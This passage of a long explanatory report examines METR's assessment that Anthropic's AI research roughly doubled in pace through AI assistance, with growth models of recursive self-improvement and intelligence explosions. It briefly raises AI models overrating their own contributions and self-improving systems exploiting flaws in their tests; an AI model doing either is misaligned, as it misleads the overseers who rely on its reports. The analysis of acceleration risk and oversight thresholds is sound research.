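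Researchers look for an acceleration by plotting the scores against time and fitting one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If models went from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That means Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it.

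The interval shows how uncertain the ratio is, assuming the method is right. Choices within the method, such as which models to include, matter more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and a ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

One of these alternatives included models from all developers and gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its recent pace look more exceptional than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models could distort the comparison. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's main result.

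The points on any index of this kind also have no natural meaning. Twice as many points a year is twice as much progress only if a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as one lower down. METR saw some evidence that growth in AECI had at times understated growth in real-world impact. But the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR contrasted these well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, with "messy" ones that are harder to define. Progress on messy tasks, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work, may have accelerated much less, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

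Revenue growth can be misleading as a measure of AI's real-world value, though it might seem a better guide than benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

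METR also gave a broader judgement based on all the evidence it had seen, including what Anthropic later redacted. The team disagreed internally, but most staff on the project thought Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, which would mean about 16 months or three years of progress in a year. This range is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because it is the team's opinion about the company as a whole, while the interval comes from a single calculation.

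### What caused the acceleration

For many years AI models improved largely because developers trained them with more computing power. Anthropic used more in 2026 too, but METR was confident that this did not explain why progress had sped up. The old trend already reflected steady growth in training compute, so compute could have sped up progress only if it had started growing faster.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI. It called this figure substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

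The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If the company was working at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase was 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. By this simple calculation, AI alone would have brought the company to about 1.7 times its old pace. If the true pace was only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.24 times.

This is probably the weakest of METR's main figures, at least for readers outside the company, because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use AI. METR's public argument relies mostly on ruling out other explanations for a sustained acceleration. METR also notes that staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. The argument depends on whether METR considered all the plausible alternatives, and much of the evidence readers would need to check that is missing.

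Anthropic's staff told METR that AI accelerated research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR's result is therefore evidence about a research organisation in which people use AI heavily, and doesn't show that AI could run the organisation.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR used this right and published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

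Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

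This argument is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so are instructions for speeding it up. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous and how much is a trade secret. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If Congress kept the evidence confidential, a subpoena would let someone with no commercial stake see it without giving it to competitors.

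Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires overall progress to be twice as fast as normal, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Since the spring, METR and Anthropic had disagreed over how to show that a model was below the threshold.

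In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could automate all of it.

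METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence that was not public, a weakness that METR's own assessment shared six months later.

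In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Anthropic could therefore no longer point to hard tasks that its models failed, and had to rely more on estimates of its own research pace.

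METR also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration as just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

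A figure of 1.97 is less than two, but someone who read in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

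Between the two reports, Anthropic gave further estimates in the system cards for two new models. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models.

| Date | Source | Estimated acceleration |
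|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August 2026 | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR, from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The August statement compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, so the figures do not form a single trend. Both can be right. If the company moved 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied four fifths of the increase, AI had not doubled the company's speed, but total progress had nearly doubled. Since July, the threshold in Anthropic's policy has been a doubling of total progress, so METR's comparison is closer to the one needed to judge whether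 the threshold has been met.

At the start of November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appears in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

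The case for her view is fairly strong. METR's best estimate is close to two, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. The best objection is that the baseline may be too slow. Anthropic must compare its current pace with the fastest it ever sustained without significant help from AI, and METR warned that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The ratio would be lower against a faster period, perhaps well below two.

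The public evidence shows that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but can't settle whether the exact figure was above or below two, because the answer depends on how one draws a line through a handful of scores. The threshold is supposed to give early warning, so a company this close to it has little reason to wait for a more precise number before acting.

Anthropic has incentives both to understate and to overstate its progress. Crossing the threshold brings demands for stronger security and monitoring, but rapid progress could attract investors, and the company planned to go public later in November. McCandlish said on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

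### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company was moving only twice as fast, which might seem odd if people were really 12 times as productive.

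Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work on a project by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its old time, so the whole thing speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the rest still takes 1 − *p* of the original time. However large *s* becomes, the whole project can therefore speed up by at most 1/(1 − *p*), a limit known as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up half of the work, the limit is twofold.

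| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does that share 6 times as fast | AI does it 12 times as fast | AI does it in no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half of the work, increasing the speedup on that half from sixfold to twelvefold barely changes the overall speedup, because the other half still takes as long as before. A twelvefold gain would produce a twofold gain overall if it applied to about 55% of the work. That share is calculated from the two gains, and nobody has measured it.

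Even if the staff are right that each of them gets through 12 times as much work, AI research may speed up by much less, because a large training run still takes weeks and experiments still have to wait for chips. If people spend half of the time it takes to build a new model waiting for computers, speeding up the people can at most double the pace. Companies can partly get around this limit by working on something else during the wait or by finding experiments that need fewer chips.

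The staff's estimates may also be wrong. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not necessarily carry over to the whole company. It is hard to judge how long a task would take without AI when nobody has done it that way for a year.

Similar claims had met with doubt before. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a straightforward interpretation of a fourfold gain is that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking, without getting tired. The article considers this very unlikely and says that it would radically change the author's forecasts if it were true. A twelvefold gain in the same sense would be far more surprising.

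People's estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that AI lets people quickly do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an extra chart or tidying code. Someone who makes the chart in five minutes instead of an hour has worked 12 times as fast, but the chart adds little value.

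AI has become so useful that controlled trials, which should be more reliable than surveys, no longer measure its benefit well. In one METR study, researchers decided for each task whether a developer could use AI. METR (2026) found that developers held back some tasks because they dreaded doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. AI helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make its benefit look smaller than it is. Because surveys may exaggerate the gain and trials may understate it, there is good reason to measure the whole company's progress instead.

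### Counting the work that AI does

The companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. These are easier to produce than estimates of acceleration, but harder to draw conclusions from.

The simplest measure is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared programs as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research this represented. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and put the figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.

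The argument depends heavily on the assumption about quality. AI can easily write long code where a person would have written something short, so eight times as many lines could contain much less than eight times as much useful work. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His result also concerns each researcher's output, which can double without doubling the company's progress.

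Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an estimate of the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

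There are good reasons not to rely on that extrapolation. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate its own contribution. The share also depends on how one divides research into pieces. If Claude led a thousand small experiments and people made the one decision that determined all of them, a count of pieces would make the research look almost fully automated. The last few pieces may also be the hardest to automate, so the share could rise steeply from 1% to 26% and still level off well before 100%.

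The index is consistent with METR's finding about assistance. If Claude had done 26% of the old workload instantly and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, Claude would also have had to help substantially with the remaining work, which people still led. The index is therefore not a measure of speed, because a low score is compatible with a large acceleration.

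On September 6, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. In September, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

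"Automated" somewhat overstates what OpenAI described, although its definition does include human direction. The time saved depends on how much attention each intervention takes, which a count of successful tasks doesn't measure. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting a job that would have taken two days has saved almost all of that time, while one who has to reread everything the agent did may have saved very little.

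Results are much less impressive when AI works with less human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so they could not simply look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

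This study tests whether experts on the question find the finished research convincing, which the company figures mostly don't measure. But it covers only two cases, enough to show that agents sometimes fail at open-ended research but not how often. The original authors may also have judged the work harshly because they already knew how they would have answered the question. The company models that METR studied were newer than either model in the experiment.

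The technology writer Ramez Naam made a broader objection in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He interpreted OpenAI's results as showing that newer models were not clearly better at real research tasks. If he is right, some of the rapid improvement on benchmarks has not carried over to the work that matters most for automating research. That would fit METR's warning that progress on well-specified tasks may not extend to messy ones.

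Flat results on such tasks are still weak evidence against a doubling at Anthropic. They concern another company, and testing whether a model can finish a task alone misses most of the benefit to a researcher who uses it as an assistant. A model might fail at the same final step as its predecessor but complete the earlier steps in half the time. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar when the agents handled all of the engineering but produced research that the authors would not accept. Such an agent could help an engineer work much faster, even though it would score zero as an independent scientist.

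Public tests may also fall further behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. AI companies' best models are not public, and the companies can run their models with far more computing power than an outside tester can afford. Even a good outside test of a released model can therefore understate what AI contributes inside the company that built it.

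## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, but that does not show that the pace will keep rising. A company could double its pace once and stay at that pace for years. An intelligence explosion requires each better model to speed up research further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

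Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its software every 6 months, and AI assistants cut that to 3 months. If later assistants are no more useful for research, each doubling will keep taking 3 months. If each generation helps more than the last, the doublings might take 3 months, then 2.8, then 2.6. The two cases look the same for the first few months, so even a perfect measurement of today's acceleration couldn't show which one is happening.

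People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both cases. In a July research note, METR (2026) lists writers who apply it to any feedback from AI models to AI research, and others who reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense is not new. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

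In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff and no chips. They argue that full automation would not guarantee this, because the machines might find each improvement harder than the one before. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

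### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI research after full automation. The paper came out on September 28 and has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

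The model tracks *A*, the efficiency of a company's software, which is roughly how much useful AI the company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate of *A* by 2^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how strongly effort speeds up growth. Past progress slows growth because the easy improvements have already been made. Each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β, where β (beta) measures the strength of this slowdown.

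Once AI does all the research, effort rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then when *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by about 1.41. The growth rate rises by about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If λ is 0.4 and β is unchanged, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.32, which doesn't offset the greater difficulty, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

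| | First doubling | Second | Third | Eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 6 months | 5.6 months | 5.2 months | 3 months |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 6 months | 6.4 months | 6.9 months | 12 months |

These values are only illustrations. Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but more and more slowly.

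Even if *r* is below 1, full automation could bring an enormous one-off jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

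Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.4, progress would become about 16 times as fast. Progress would then slow, but the next ten doublings would still take about five months instead of five years. A feedback loop that fades could therefore still produce several years of progress in one year, unless something other than the number of researchers limited it.

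### Published estimates of *r*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a feedback loop that fades.

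Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a company would make in about five weeks the progress that now takes a year.

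If the formula held forever, all the later doublings would take less than two more months in total, and *A* would become infinite. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although in practice researchers often duplicate each other's work. One possible reason is that companies were adding chips at the same time as researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* look too high. The answer would change if β stayed the same and a little over a quarter of λ really came from chips, because *r* would then fall below 1.

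Other errors could push the estimate up or down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise the estimate of *r*. The model used to estimate *r* also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, gains in quality could matter much more than this assumes.

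Cunningham and colleagues use a cruder method, comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in all research inputs, including chips. They assume that both triple each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio for labour alone would be lower. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when the whole process of building a model is counted, which would give a ratio of about 2.1 with the same growth in inputs. Published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a feedback loop that dies out to one that keeps accelerating.

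### Whether better researchers can do without more chips

The main objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that AI research needs experiments, which require computing power. Testing an idea for a better model usually means training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for R&D went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. A million AI researchers could think of many more experiments, but the supply of chips would limit how many they could run.

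How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two contribute equally at first, and a company then multiplies its research labour without adding chips. The table shows how many times more research it would do. The rows use elasticities of substitution of 0.5, 1 and 2, which are economists' measure of how easily one input replaces another.

| How well labour replaces computing power | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
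|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Well (2) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If labour is a poor substitute for chips, adding AI researchers can at most double the output, and the loop soon stops, whatever the initial value of *r*. If labour is a good substitute, the shortage of chips slows the loop but doesn't stop it.

Research skill can probably replace some computing power. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, notice a bug before it wastes a week of computing time, or learn from a small test what others would learn from a large one. But an idea can work in a small model and fail in a large one. If companies must test ideas on models nearly as large as their best, experiments will get more expensive as the best models grow.

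Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power to try to measure how well one replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this obstacle, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs by the same proportion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way.

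Some evidence suggests that gains in software efficiency depend on the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that, in the main phase of training, software efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have missed such improvements or gained much less from them.

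However, researchers already use very small training runs to predict how large models will perform, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions. AI researchers might also turn to methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. OpenAI's use of its computing power is indirect evidence that AI labour is worth having even when chips are scarce. In July it reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was probably tiny at the start, though, so we can't infer how far the company would go in diverting chips from experiments.

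Forecasters already make assumptions about whether faster AI research would feed on itself, often without much data. Todd wrote in spring 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because progress also needs computing power. If the same relationship held for larger gains, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up progress only about 2.4 times.

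Companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Their answers would be rough but informed, because they ration chips every week.

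In practice the stock of chips won't stay fixed, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop. It runs more slowly than the software loop because it requires building factories, power plants and data centres. It can also meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. Growth in computing power could keep AI research accelerating even if software alone could not, but the pace of construction would then limit the acceleration.

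### Training time, data and the easy gains

Improvements in AI also often take a long time to feed back into research. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in a model that also compares the gain from better AI with the growing difficulty of improving it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of improvement rapidly approaches zero. That cannot happen as long as training runs have a minimum length, but progress could still be very fast. If every generation took three months, a company could double its efficiency in one generation, quadruple it in the next and multiply it by eight in the one after that. Developers can also improve an existing model without repeating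 its main training run.

A shortage of data may hold back some abilities much more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, developers have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and quickly measure whether it runs better. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

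For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems while its usefulness in most jobs kept improving at about the old rate. A narrow acceleration could still become broad if AI researchers discovered, for example, how to make models learn new skills from very few examples.

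They also expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. Suppose two parts of training cost the same amount, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by almost half, but further work on the cheaper part saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use.

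*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may fill many baskets quickly but still leave the fruit at the top of the tree. METR tested AI models on this kind of optimisation using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR asked six AI models to continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

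The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contestants needed 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. But an intelligence explosion would have to continue in mature research fields like this one, so the result is still some evidence about whether one could happen.

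### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. The September 15 version of their paper measures AI ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. In past data, doubling training efficiency raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or about 15% per point.

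To see how far off this was, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview said it made them four times as productive. If that gain came from the 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point and doubled about every eight points. On these figures, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

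Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. They also note that making people more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because people are only one input to research. Both points support their conclusion that AI progress did not yet sustain its own acceleration.

The conclusion is still fragile, because it depends on setting *r* at 1. If the estimate of tenfold yearly growth in efficiency is right and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would already exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which coding agents improved greatly, so the latest models could be adding more than 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising.

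The reported productivity gain doubled within months in Anthropic's later staff polls, so the answer could change quickly. If taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But the polls are weak evidence, so they justify measuring the feedback loop again but not concluding that it has begun.

Chan and colleagues rely on the same analysis and reach a similar conclusion, that the gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. They find a coherent route to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, but this does not show that an explosion is likely. The two METR researchers who helped write the economics paper take much the same view in their July note, where they write that an acceleration could stall in several ways but that the evidence for none of them is overwhelming.

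### Doubts about self-improving AI

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. He points out that computer systems that refine their own performance have existed for decades, but he thinks it is much harder to build AI that can do the research needed to create a more powerful successor. He argues that to improve itself recursively, an AI would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

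His point about hardware is the compute objection again, which is strong if labour can't replace chips. He is also right to set the older systems apart, because they got better at a fixed task, such as playing a game, and not at designing programs. But today's models already write most of the code for their successors, which is at least part of the research he has in mind. Thickstun argues more specifically that efforts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. That fits the NanoGPT result, though a few good counterexamples would overturn the claim.

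Live Science describes a small experiment in self-improvement in which an AI system, A-Evolve-Training, tried to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, the system tested different training methods and used the results of each round to plan the next. The language model's scores rose modestly, but four rounds are far too few to show whether the gains would have grown or shrunk.

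Researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for describing such systems in a preprint of September 10, which had not yet been peer reviewed. At the lower levels, people lead the development. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they improve the way they improve themselves. The researchers accept that this could need enormous computing power as well as human supervision, and that it would be pointless if the gains from each round didn't justify the resources used. Somebody would also have to check that a system was becoming more capable and not just better at exploiting flaws in its tests.

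The scale measures who does the work, while the growth model measures whether the work is speeding up, so a Level 5 system with *r* below 1 would run its own research but make slower and slower progress. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. If she is right, forecasts of full automation need a definition that works for a gradual change.

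### When AI might take over the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would choose to give up. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The researcher milestone is much closer to full automation because it includes choosing what to study.

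The group's forecasts have moved a great deal. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a person three years, 80% of the time, to completing one-year tasks at the same rate.

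*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecast dates only slightly in August, but it added a method that no longer depended on task length and instead extrapolated from estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Within a week, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

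| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder by mid-2028 (median) | The length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling about every four months |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor | A personal judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A company target, not a prediction |
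| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | AI research projects lasting months automated by mid-2028 | Task length keeps doubling about every three months |
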